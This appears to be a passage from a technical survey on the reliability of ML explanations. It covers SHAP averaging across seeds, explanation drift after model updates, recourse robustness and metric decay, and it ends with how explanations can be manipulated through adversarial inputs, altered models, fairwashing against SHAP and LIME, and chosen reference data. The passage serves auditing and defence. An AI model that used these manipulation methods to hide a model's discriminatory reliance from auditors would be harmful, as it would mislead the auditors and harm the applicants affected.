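Anyone who wants an explanation that is true to the data can combine many training runs instead of relying on one. Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which trains at least 25 models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results across models. Features that swap places in the ranking at random from one model to the next end up with nearly equal averages, and DASH reports them as tied.

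The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. If the difference between their importance averages Δ across models and has a standard deviation of *σ*, the formula is

$$M_{\min}=\frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

which leaves about a 5 percent chance of getting the pair in the wrong order. With *σ* = 0.10 and Δ = 0.05, eleven models are enough. With Δ = 0.01, it takes 271. Caraker and colleagues report that 25 models bring the rate of reversals below 1 percent, but by the same reasoning this can only hold for pairs whose average difference is at least about half of *σ*. For closer pairs the honest answer is a tie. Their test declares one when the average difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error, and they suggest running it on five models first to see whether there is a problem.

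*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* describes a stricter approach from earlier work, which looks for a consensus among the models in the Rashomon set. This approach can leave some features unranked relative to each other instead of forcing them into a single list. Neither approach covers the whole Rashomon set in practice. For example, running one program with 25 different seeds does not test equally accurate models of another type.

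Comparing explanations across retrained models can take a lot of computing time. Fast versions of SHAP exist for tree models, but with general-purpose SHAP, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain a single model's predictions for 9,000 applicants. At that rate, explaining 25 models would take about 25 days, plus the time to train them.

Averaging explanations across models can also misdescribe the model that made the decision. For the lender's applicant, the average of (2.0, 0) and (0, 1.9) is (1.0, 0.95), which gives tax nearly as much weight as income. If the lender used the first model, tax had no effect on the decision, but a refusal letter based on the average could still cite it. The lender can avoid this by scoring applicants with the average of the models, though every decision would then require running all of them. SHAP values for an average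 of models equal the average of their SHAP values, as long as the signs are kept and the baseline is the same, so (1.0, 0.95) would be a faithful explanation of a score of 1.95.

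## What happens to explanations and their scores when a model is updated on new data?

Explanations should stay the same when a lender retrains its model on the same data. But a lender updates its model on new data so that the model will reflect what has changed since last year's records, such as higher prices and new methods of fraud. An explanation that stays the same through such an update may be out of date.

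Suppose a credit score of 3*a* + *b* becomes *a* + 3*b* after the lender adds a year of new applications. An applicant who differs from the baseline by 1 on both features scores 4 under either model, but the correct attribution changes from (3, 1) to (1, 3). The evaluator has to check three things separately:

- **Is the new explanation faithful to the new model?** Here (1, 3) is.
- **Does the old explanation still describe the new model?** The old explanation ranks *a* first, and removing *a* now lowers the score by 1. Removing *b* lowers it by 3.
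- **Does the metric still mean the same thing?** A score of 0.50 before the update and 0.50 after it may not indicate the same quality.

### Fraud detection over four time windows

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied the first two questions on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of payment transactions. Ozechi used the earliest 60 percent (354,324 transactions) as training data and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 each.

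In each window, 54 to 70 percent of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution than in the training period. The link between the features and fraud still seems to have held, since a separate classifier trained on the early fraud labels did not do significantly worse on any later window.

The model under study was an Isolation Forest, which builds trees by repeatedly splitting the data at random and flags the transactions that few splits separate from the rest. The explainer, ExIFFI, follows a transaction down each tree and scores the feature used at each split. A split that takes the transaction from a group of 100 to a group of 5 gives the feature a score of 100/5 = 20, and one that takes it from 100 to 50 gives a score of 2.

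To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced the five top-ranked features with their medians from the training period and recorded the relative change in the model's score:

$$\frac{|\text{score}(x')-\text{score}(x)|}{|\text{score}(x)+\epsilon|}$$

where *x′* is the altered transaction and *ε* a constant that prevents division by zero. A larger change is better. Replacing only the top feature changed the score about 24 times as much as replacing a random one, so the explanations clearly carried information about the model.

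The study compares three kinds of model. The static model was not trained on any data from after the training period. Four others were each trained on a single window, and the cumulative models were each trained on all the data up to a given window. The table gives the average change in score, in percent. The first three columns show the results of testing each kind of model with its own explanations, and the fourth shows the results of testing the cumulative models with the static model's explanations of the same transactions.

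| Window | Static model | Model trained on that window | Cumulative model | Cumulative model, old explanation | Old ÷ current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.72 |

The static model's fidelity fell by 9.1 percent between the first window and the last. Fidelity also fell for the four single-window models, each followed across all the windows, by 3.5 to 10.7 percent. Ozechi concludes that explanations become less faithful as the data drift.

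A milder reading of the decline is that the static model's decisions may have come to depend on more features. Its five top features held 18 percent of the attribution in the first window and 17 percent in the last. When a decision depends on more features, replacing five of them changes the score less, even if the explanation is perfectly accurate. The cumulative models don't show the decline. But comparing their scores with other models' is unreliable because models differ in how strongly they react to altered inputs, a problem Crothers and colleagues found with BERT and RoBERTa.

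The last column avoids that problem by testing two explanations on the same model. Its ratios of 0.72 to 0.77 agree with the underlying figures. They mean that the old explanation's effect is 23 to 28 percent smaller than the current one's, which makes the current one's 30 to 39 percent larger, not 25 to 30 percent as the paper states. Random features changed the score by only about 0.2 percent, so the features chosen by the old explanations were still far better than random ones.

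Old explanations did worse than new ones by a roughly constant margin, and Ozechi recommends generating new explanations after every update. That advice is sound, but drift may not be the cause of the gap. The gap was already present in the first window, when at least 85 percent of the cumulative model's training data was the same as the static model's, and it didn't grow as more new data came in. An Isolation Forest chooses its splits at random, so explanations of the same transaction will differ somewhat even between two forests trained on identical data. Training a second static model with another seed and computing the same ratio would show how much of the gap comes from retraining alone.

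In this experiment, monitoring the static model's performance would have revealed the loss of fidelity, despite the paper's warning that such monitoring will not. The model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the same four windows.

### Subtracting the old explanation from the new one

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, examine the update itself. They explain the same input with the old model *A* and the new model *B* and subtract:

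$$\Delta\phi(x)=\phi_B(x)-\phi_A(x)$$

In the lender's case, subtracting the old explanation from the new one gives (1, 3) − (3, 1) = (−2, 2), so the model now relies less on *a* and more on *b*. The explainer replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value and records how far the output falls. Both explanations must use the same baseline and the same class, or the subtraction would compare different quantities.

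The audit then checks whether the change in attributions tracks the change in output, Δ*f* = *f*_B − *f*_A. It uses two measures for this, delta conservation error (DCE) and behaviour–attribution coupling (BAC):

$$\text{DCE}=\operatorname{mean}_x\Big|\sum_j\Delta\phi_j(x)-\Delta f(x)\Big| \qquad \text{BAC}=\operatorname{corr}_x\Big(\sum_j|\Delta\phi_j(x)|,\;|\Delta f(x)|\Big)$$

For this applicant, the attribution changes have a total size of 4 but add up to 0, which matches the unchanged score, so the conservation error is 0. If the new model were 3*a* + *b* + 1, no attribution would change but every score would rise by 1, and the error would be 1. The error can therefore be non-zero even when both explanations are exact, simply because the two models differ at the baseline.

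Other measures compare the two explanations directly. Examples are the overlap of their top ten features and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when each feature has the same share of the total attribution in both explanations.

Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 updates, using three pairs of settings for each of five types of model on three small datasets. The data stayed the same, so the results concern only changes in settings, though the method would work equally well for new data.

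| Type of model | Size of attribution change | DCE | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.23 | 29.61 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.36 | 17.97 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.30 | 5.00 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.19 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

Hemmat and Fatemi conclude from the first column that forests shift their reliance the most, but this result is at least partly due to a difference in units. When a model has no built-in decision score, as with forests and nearest neighbours in the library they used, the audit uses log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With five neighbours, *p* can be exactly 1, which makes the log-odds infinite, or about 20.7 if the code adds a constant of 10⁻⁹. If one neighbour then changes its vote, *p* falls to 0.8 and the log-odds fall to 1.4.

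Five of the audit's updates had a conservation error of exactly 0 and identical top-ten lists, but all five seem to compare a model with itself. Three change only how the model searches for the nearest neighbours, and both searches find the same ones. One switches a forest from trying √13 features at each split to trying log₂13, and both round down to 3. The last switches between two settings of a support vector machine that are equal on standardised data. Hemmat and Fatemi present these results as evidence that the audit recognises cosmetic changes. They are useful tests of the software, but they don't show that the audit can recognise a harmless change between two different models.

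On another dataset, that last switch had a coupling of 0.956, among the highest in the study. A correlation doesn't depend on how large the changes are, so it can be high even when they are as small as rounding errors.

Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as benign if the attributions barely change, the top-ten overlap is above 0.9, the coupling is below 0.2 and the conservation error is about 0. They call it risky if the coupling is below 0.2 and the attributions change a lot, or if the divergence exceeds 0.15. Whether an update exceeds that divergence limit can depend on the base of the logarithm. The lender's update has a divergence of 0.13 with natural logarithms and 0.19 with base-2 logarithms.

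### Drift between training epochs

An evaluator can also track attributions while a model is still learning from the new data. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on two classification tasks for five epochs each. After each epoch, the gradient × input method assigned an attribution to every word in the same 500 texts. Drift *D*ₜ is 1 minus the rank correlation between an epoch's attributions and the previous epoch's, averaged over the texts.

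The stabilisation point is the first epoch at which the average of *D*ₜ and *D*ₜ₊₁ is no higher than the median drift of the whole run. It was epoch 3 in every run, and Dhayalkar concludes that the models' evidence settles early.

The definition makes that result almost inevitable. Five epochs give four drift values. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for epochs 2 to 5. Their median is 0.25. The first pair, 0.5 and 0.3, averages 0.40, and the second pair, 0.3 and 0.2, averages 0.25, which equals the median, so the stabilisation point is epoch 3. Any four steadily falling values give the same answer, whether the drift ends near zero or remains high, so the drift values themselves are more informative than the stabilisation point.

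In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a marker word that indicated the label to 80 percent of the training texts but none of the validation texts. The share of attribution on the marker peaked around epoch 3. The stabilisation point was again epoch 3, so it gave no warning. The attribution on the marker did reveal the shortcut, but a developer can only track that for a word they already suspect. Accuracy also gave some warning. For DistilBERT on one of the tasks, it was 83.5 percent at epoch 3 with the shortcut and 88.1 percent without.

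### Advice that stops working

Some explanations tell people what to change to get a different decision. A rejected loan applicant may learn that raising their credit score by 50 points would lead to approval. Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse, and they call the hypothetical applicant with the higher score a counterfactual. Raising a credit score takes months, and by then the lender may have a new model that rejects the applicant despite the higher score.

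Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) set out the basic test in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They train a model, generate advice for everyone it rejects, train a second model on newer data with the same settings, and count how often the second model would still reject people who made the advised changes.

Failures are common because most methods look for the smallest change that works, which puts the applicant just past the approval threshold. For a linear model whose threshold moves by *δ* against the applicants, Rawal and colleagues derive a failure probability of 1 − e^(−ρδ), where 1/*ρ* is the average distance by which the advice overshoots the old threshold. If the average overshoot is 0.10 and the threshold moves by 0.05, 39 percent of the advice fails.

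Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, generated advice from small neural networks on four datasets and tested it on 200 changed versions of each network. The versions covered eight kinds of change, such as a new seed, added data and a different architecture. Advice from a standard method by Wachter and colleagues, which doesn't account for model changes, still worked in 52 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. A new seed, however, changed only 4.6 percent of the models' ordinary predictions on average.

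Several newer methods search for advice that will still work after the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced the first, ROAR, which optimises the advice against the worst model within a set range. *ElliCE* (2026) searches for advice that works across an approximation of the Rashomon set. The table shows some of the methods that Kostrzewa and Zięba compared, with results on home-equity credit data and a breast cancer dataset. Distance is the size of the change the person has to make.

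| Method | Survival, credit | Distance, credit | Survival, cancer | Distance, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 52.1% | 0.435 | 67.8% | 1.157 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 | 58.5% | 0.689 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 | 97.0% | 1.860 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.948 | 98.5% | 1.571 |
| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.959 | 99.9% | 1.917 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.367 | 100.0% | 2.616 |

APΔS certifies advice against small random changes to the network's weights. On the cancer data, 94 percent of its advice survived such changes, but only 11 percent survived retraining with a new seed, which the certificate correctly made no claim to cover. RobX moves the advice towards training examples to which the model assigns the desired outcome with high confidence. Its advice survived at least 99.4 percent of the time under each kind of change, but on the credit data its balanced version required changes more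 than twice as large as Wachter's method did.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object to making applicants bear the consequences of the lender's model updates. Robust advice steers people towards regions of the data where approvals dominate, which tend to reflect the majority group. Across 36 datasets, more robust advice was generally associated with a wider gap between groups in the burden of getting approved.

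Their remedy is for the lender to train *k* acceptable models and deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If a random acceptable model honours one person's advice with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent models does so with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 3, that is 0.875. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for one person at a time. If Ana's advice works under only half the acceptable models and Ben's works under only the other half, no acceptable model will work for both, however many are tried. In their experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models helped most where a moderate share of the advice already survived, and hardly at all where almost none did.

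Sometimes the new model should no longer approve applicants for making the advised change. If a higher income no longer predicts repayment, a model that still rewarded it would be out of date. Even with a more robust counterfactual method, the lender would then have to decide whether to approve people who had followed its old advice.

### When a metric loses its meaning

An update can change what a score means even when the formula stays the same. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed the model's confidence, so if an update lowers confidence on a review from 0.90 to 0.60, the highest possible score falls by the same amount. A score that drops from 0.50 to 0.40 has then risen from 56 to 67 percent of the maximum. A test's settings can also become outdated. Ozechi's test fills in medians from the training period, which may become unusual values as the data drift.

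A metric can also become a less reliable measure of quality as people build systems to score well on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, tested for this effect on the leaderboard of HotpotQA, which ranks question-answering systems by how well their answers and the sentences they cite as support match human annotations. They had 75 people rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones, then correlated the ratings with the leaderboard's metric over successive 12-month windows of submissions. The correlation fell from moderately positive to low and, for some ratings, negative.

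Higher scores could stop indicating more useful explanations even if the metric's code stays the same. For example, early systems might raise their scores by finding better evidence, while later ones raise theirs by learning the annotators' habits, such as how many sentences they usually mark.

The evidence for this is weak. With ten systems, each window contains only a few, and if the later systems were all about equally good, their ranking would be mostly noise and the correlation would fall even if nobody exploited the metric. The ratings also measured how helpful people found the explanations, so the study doesn't show that faithfulness metrics become less reliable in the same way. Still, it gives developers a reason to repeat the comparison with human ratings, or with models whose correct explanations they know, instead of validating a metric once.

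### Monitoring an updated model

A monitoring system has to separate changes in the model from changes in the data, the software and the explainer's random draws. The evaluator can do this by changing one of them at a time.

1. **Fix the test inputs.** Explain the same few hundred held-out inputs with both the old and the new model. Any difference on these inputs can't come from the data. Also explain a fresh sample of recent inputs with both models, because the fixed set will gradually stop resembling current cases.
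2. **Freeze the metric.** Record the baseline, the replacement values, the cut-offs, the similarity measure and the software versions. If a library has to change, rerun the old model under both versions before updating the model.
3. **Measure the noise.** Use the repeat-run variation of the old model's explanations to set a threshold. For each input, this can be the distance that only 5 percent of pairs of runs exceed. With 500 inputs, about 25 will cross it by chance, so 30 crossings mean little and 200 mean that the explanations have changed.
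4. **Test the old explanations on the new model.** Compare their effect with that of the new explanations and of random features, as Ozechi did.
5. **Compare attributions with behaviour.** Use the table below to decide what to do.

| Attributions | Predictions | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Within the noise | Unchanged | Keep the model under routine monitoring |
| Changed | Changed | Check that the features which gained weight make sense for the new data |
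| Changed | Unchanged | Have a person review the features that gained weight |
| Within the noise | Changed | Look for a shift that affects all inputs equally, or an explainer that doesn't respond to the model |

A person needs to review cases in the third row because accuracy checks will miss them. The lender's update from 3*a* + *b* to *a* + 3*b* left the applicant's score at 4, so anyone looking only at scores would not notice the change. If *a* is income and *b* is income tax, the change may be no larger than one caused by retraining on the same data with a new random seed, but if *b* is a postcode, the lender may have a discrimination problem.

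Stable attributions don't show that a model is still working. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, left tree models unchanged and added noise to their inputs. They report cases where false positives rose for protected groups while the SHAP attributions stayed the same. This is plausible because a fixed model can keep weighting its features the same way while its inputs become less reliable.

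Zafar and colleagues therefore combine four alarms and call for an audit if any goes off. The first compares which features are on the list of top features, and the second compares their positions. The third detects shifts in the inputs, and the fourth estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, which is useful when the true outcomes arrive months later. Using several alarms catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. If each alarm had a 5 percent chance of going off when nothing was wrong, independently of the others, at least one would go off in about 19 percent of such checks.

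## Can an explanation be changed while the model's predictions stay the same?

Retraining and new data change explanations by accident. In explanation manipulation, someone changes an explanation on purpose while the predictions still look normal. They do this by altering an input, the model or the data that the explainer uses for comparison. A lender could manipulate explanations to hide that its model relies on postcodes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) raises the concern that a manipulated heatmap could lead a doctor to biopsy the wrong place even though the diagnosis is right.

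### Changing the input

Ghorbani and his co-authors looked for a change *δ* to an image that alters the explanation as much as possible, without altering any pixel by more than *ε* or changing the predicted class:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\Phi(x),\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad \hat y(x+\delta)=\hat y(x)$$

Here Φ is the explainer and *D* measures the difference between two explanations. An explanation counts as fragile if a person can't tell the new image from the original but the two images' explanations differ substantially. The experiments tested gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with random pixel changes as a comparison. All three explainers were fragile. Depending on the choice of *D*, the attack could lower the importance of the top-ranked pixels, shift the centre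 of the heatmap or concentrate the attribution in a chosen region.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the whole heatmap in advance. They minimised

$$\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\phi^{t}\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2$$

where *φ*ᵗ is the target heatmap and *γ* sets how much weight goes to keeping the model's output fixed. The change also had to be too small to notice. In one demonstration, the new explanation was a picture of a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated it. In the main experiment, photographs received the explanations of other, unrelated photographs, such as a dog with the heatmap of a cat.

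The experiment used 100 images for each of six explainers, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output vector typically moved by only about 0.001. Keeping all the outputs nearly constant is a stricter condition than keeping the class, because even a log of every probability would show little change. Three other networks gave comparable results.

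### Why a tiny change can move the whole explanation

A model with two features can show how this happens. Let

$$f(a,b)=a+b+0.01\,\sin\big(100(a-b)\big)$$

The last term is a ripple that changes the output by at most 0.01. But it is steep, so it has a large effect on the gradient, which is 1 + cos(100(*a* − *b*)) for *a* and 1 − cos(100(*a* − *b*)) for *b*.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) |
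|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1.016, 0.984) | 2 | (0, 2) | (1.00, 1.00) |

Changing each feature by less than 2 percent shifts all of the gradient from *a* to *b*, while the output stays at 2. Integrated Gradients reduces the effect by averaging over the path from the baseline, but *b*'s share of the attribution still rises from zero to half.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the cause geometrically. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. For two nearby inputs *p* and *p*₀ on the surface, they prove that

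$$\|\Phi(p)-\Phi(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,p_0)$$

where Φ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, *λ*ₘₐₓ is the strongest curvature in the area and *d* is the distance along the surface. In the example, the rescaled gradient goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of 1.41, over a distance of about 0.027. The curvature must therefore reach at least 1.41/0.027, or about 52, which is the curvature of a circle with a radius of 0.02. Many image networks use a function called ReLU, which makes these surfaces out of flat pieces joined at sharp kinks, so there the curvature has no upper limit.

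Both gradients in the table are exactly the model's slope at their inputs, so the instability comes from the model and better software would not remove it. Both explanations would also pass a metric that checked the gradient against the model's response to very small changes in the input.

### Smoothing as a defence

If curvature is the problem, the evaluator can compute the explanation from a smoother function. SmoothGrad does this by averaging the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. With noise of standard deviation 0.02 on each feature, it gives (1.02, 0.98) at the first input in the table and (0.98, 1.02) at the second, so the attack changes each value by only 0.04.

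Dombrowski and colleagues propose a cheaper version. They replace each ReLU with a rounded curve called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A smaller *β* makes the curve rounder, and the bound on how far the gradient can turn provably shrinks in proportion to *β*. The original network still makes the predictions, and the rounded copy is used only for the explanation. Lowering *β* restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the defence can target the smoothed explanation directly, but smoothed explanations were still substantially harder to manipulate than ordinary ones. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

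Another drawback of the defence is that the explanation describes a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. In the example, smoothing gives *a* and *b* equal weight, which is a good summary of *a* + *b* but wrong for someone who wants to know what a very small change at (1, 1) would do. A developer could avoid the mismatch by penalising curvature during training, which makes the deployed model itself smoother, but this requires retraining and may reduce accuracy.

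### An attack without access to the model

The attacks described so far need the network's weights, which an outsider rarely has. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that uses only the predictions and explanations that a system returns. It takes a photograph from the class that the model ranks second and faintly blends that photograph's most important pixels into the original image. This takes one step, whereas the earlier attacks made hundreds or thousands of small adjustments.

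They measured success as the total absolute change in the attributions, divided by the total size of the original attributions. For comparison, they also added random noise of matching strength to the same images. The table shows results for a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT, at the weakest setting, a moderate one and the strongest. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network and ViT-B16 is a transformer.

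| Network and strength | Explanation change, attack | Explanation change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, weakest | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.33% | 0.14% |
| ResNet-18, moderate | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-18, strongest | 110.6% | 96.4% | 16.76% | 6.92% |
| ViT-B16, weakest | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.34% | 0.06% |
| ViT-B16, moderate | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41% | 0.46% |
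| ViT-B16, strongest | 188.8% | 122.0% | 12.97% | 2.74% |

On the transformer, the attack changed explanations about twice as much as noise did at the weak and moderate settings. On ResNet-18, it changed them only slightly more than noise at the moderate setting and less than noise at the weakest. The attack also altered the images more than noise did, by a standard measure of image similarity, and changed the model's confidence more. So for ResNet-18, there is little evidence that the attack does more than disturb an already unstable explainer.

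The noise columns may matter more to an evaluator. Faint random noise changed ResNet-18's explanations by half while changing its confidence by less than 1 percent, so different explanations for two nearly identical images are not evidence of an attack.

### Changing the model

A company that wants to mislead an auditor can change its model instead of tampering with inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues mention earlier work that adds a constant to every input and changes the network's first layer to cancel it. Take the model 2*a* + *b* and the input (1, 1). Gradient × input gives 2 to *a* and 1 to *b*. If the company adds 10 to column *b* and has the model subtract 10, the output is still 3, but gradient × input now gives 2 to *a* and 11 to *b*. The same thing happens innocently whenever someone changes the units or the zero point of a column. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions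 as before if the evaluator also moves the baseline by 10, which is easy to do.

A more general weakness comes from the inputs that never occur. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that if a function's values are fixed on the real data, its slopes in directions that lead away from the data can be anything at all. Suppose that income *a* and income tax *b*, suitably rescaled, are equal for every real applicant. Consider the models

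$$f_k(a,b)=a+k(b-a)$$

Since *b* − *a* is zero for all real applicants, these models all give the same applicant the same score for any *k*. But the gradient is (1 − *k*, *k*). With *k* = 0 the model seems to use only income, with *k* = 1 only tax, and with *k* = 100 the gradient is (−99, 100). A company can pick the explanation it wants and train the model to match, and no test on real applicants will show a difference. There are far more ways to do this with photographs than with a two-column table, because most ways of altering thousands of pixels produce something that isn't a photograph.

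The evaluator can prevent this manipulation by keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the data. In the example, that part is (0.5, 0.5) for every *k*. But a model that uses only income also gets (0.5, 0.5), so when two features always move together, this defence can't show which one the model uses. With real data, the evaluator also has to estimate which directions are realistic, and errors in that estimate make some manipulation possible again.

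### Fairwashing, and how a model can hide from SHAP and LIME

Fairwashing is using explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, credit Aïvodji and colleagues with formalizing it as building a stand-in model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations. Popoola and Sheppard also cite Slack and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that a model can cause LIME and SHAP to produce misleading explanations.

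LIME and the common forms of SHAP send a model altered inputs, most of which do not resemble any real person's data. A model that can distinguish these inputs from real data may behave well on them but badly on real people. Hsia and colleagues' film-review wrapper also exploited the difference between altered and real inputs.

Suppose a lender records income (1 if high), postcode (1 if favoured) and a third column that always equals the sum of the other two in genuine records. If a row obeys that rule, the model's score is the postcode. If not, the score is the income. SHAP explains an applicant (1, 1, 2) against the baseline (0, 0, 0) by sending these rows to the model:

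| Values taken from the applicant | Row | Obeys the rule? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | Yes | 0 |
| Income | (1, 0, 0) | No | 1 |
| Postcode | (0, 1, 0) | No | 0 |
| Third column | (0, 0, 2) | No | 0 |
| Income and postcode | (1, 1, 0) | No | 1 |
| Income and third column | (1, 0, 2) | No | 1 |
| Postcode and third column | (0, 1, 2) | No | 0 |
| All three | (1, 1, 2) | Yes | 1 |

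The score is 1 exactly when the row includes the applicant's income. SHAP therefore gives 1 to income and 0 to postcode, although postcode alone decides the score of every real applicant. SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but six of its eight queries to the model described people who don't exist, and the model scores those differently. Faithfulness metrics that fill in missing features the same way may also give misleading results.

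The disguise does not work for every applicant. An applicant with a low income in a favoured postcode, (0, 1, 1), also scores 1. Because that income equals the baseline's, SHAP gives it no credit and splits the score equally between postcode and the third column. An auditor is more likely to see the problem by looking at many explanations, particularly of people whose outcome is hard to justify, than by looking at a few typical cases.

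Restricting SHAP to realistic inputs also helps. Suppose the four possible combinations of income and postcode are equally common, and SHAP fills in missing features only with values that fit the known ones. For the applicant (1, 1, 2), it now gives 0 to income, 0.25 to postcode and 0.25 to the third column. This reveals the model's reliance on postcode, but half of the credit goes to a column that makes no difference to how the model ranks real people. The auditor also has to estimate the realistic values, and if the estimates are slightly off, a model that is good at detecting artificial rows may still detect the ones SHAP creates.

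Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations produced after training, by an explainer with access only to a model's answers, can't be used to certify that the model treats groups fairly. The lender's model supports this conclusion, since a fair-looking explanation of one applicant didn't show that the model was fair. They also credit the 2020 work on off-manifold gradients with showing that no such explainer can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. But the theorem in that work shows only that gradients can mislead, and an auditor can use other evidence.

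For instance, the auditor can skip the explainer and compare realistic applicants directly. The applicants (1, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 1) have the same income and both obey the lender's rule, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. The lender can't hide this difference without changing the model's decisions about real people. Such pairs are harder to find when there are hundreds of columns, and the test covers only the comparisons that the auditor thinks to make.

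### Changing the reference data

The manipulator can also leave the model and the applicant's data unchanged and alter the reference data that the explainer compares the applicant with. SHAP uses reference rows to fill in for missing features, and no single choice of rows is correct. Sarpong and Commey list a row of zeros, the population average and a sample of the training data as common choices.

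Suppose a model scores applicants by their income, minus 2 if their postcode is flagged. An applicant with an income of 4 and a flagged postcode scores 2. For a model that only adds up its weighted features, SHAP's attribution for each feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average.

| Reference rows | Average income | Share flagged | Average score | Attribution, income | Attribution, postcode |
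|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical customers | 3.0 | 50% | 2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Selected customers | 3.8 | 90% | 2.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The lender compares the applicant mostly with other people from flagged postcodes, which cuts the apparent effect of the postcode by four fifths. An auditor who searches the reference rows for unrealistic inputs finds nothing, because every row can be a real customer. Comparing the rows' average score with the average for all customers doesn't reveal the selection either, because the selected customers have higher incomes, which offset the effect of their postcodes on the average.

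The same effect can arise without any intent to deceive, as it did when Hwang and colleagues summarised SHAP's background rows by clustering. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that includes the study's reference, so readers can see an odd choice. But "a sample of customers" would describe both rows of the table. It would be safer for the auditor to draw the sample, or to compare the sample's average on every column with that of the whole customer base. This takes little computation, but the lender has to hand over its data.

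### Changing the prediction and keeping the explanation

Some reviewers treat a sensible explanation as a sign that the prediction is right. An attacker can exploit this by changing the prediction while keeping the explanation close to what a reviewer expects. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on heart recordings and other data measured over time. Its attack, TSEF, requires full knowledge of the classifier and the explainer. TSEF tries to force a randomly chosen wrong class while the explanation keeps highlighting a reference region, such as the stretch of the recording that justified the correct class. It may change each value by up to 10 percent of the recording's range.

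The table compares TSEF with PGD, a standard attack that tries only to change the prediction. Success is the share of recordings that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen wrong class. Alignment measures how well the attributions rank the reference region above everything else, using the area under a precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The figures are for the explainer TIMEX++. The last column shows alignment after adding random noise, which seldom changed the prediction. The first three datasets are synthetic.

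| Dataset | Success, PGD | Success, TSEF | Alignment, PGD | Alignment, TSEF | Alignment, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 84.6% | 84.8% | 0.258 | 0.845 | 0.786 |
| SeqComb-UV | 50.2% | 56.8% | 0.465 | 0.577 | 0.471 |
| SeqComb-MV | 74.5% | 78.9% | 0.484 | 0.661 | 0.452 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 94.6% | 95.1% | 0.639 | 0.713 | 0.636 |

TSEF changed at least as many predictions as PGD and kept the explanations closer to the reference on all four datasets. According to Wang and colleagues, the difference arises because PGD makes small changes to almost every point in a recording, while TSEF changes only a few connected stretches. Each point PGD changes can pick up a little attribution, which adds up over a long recording.

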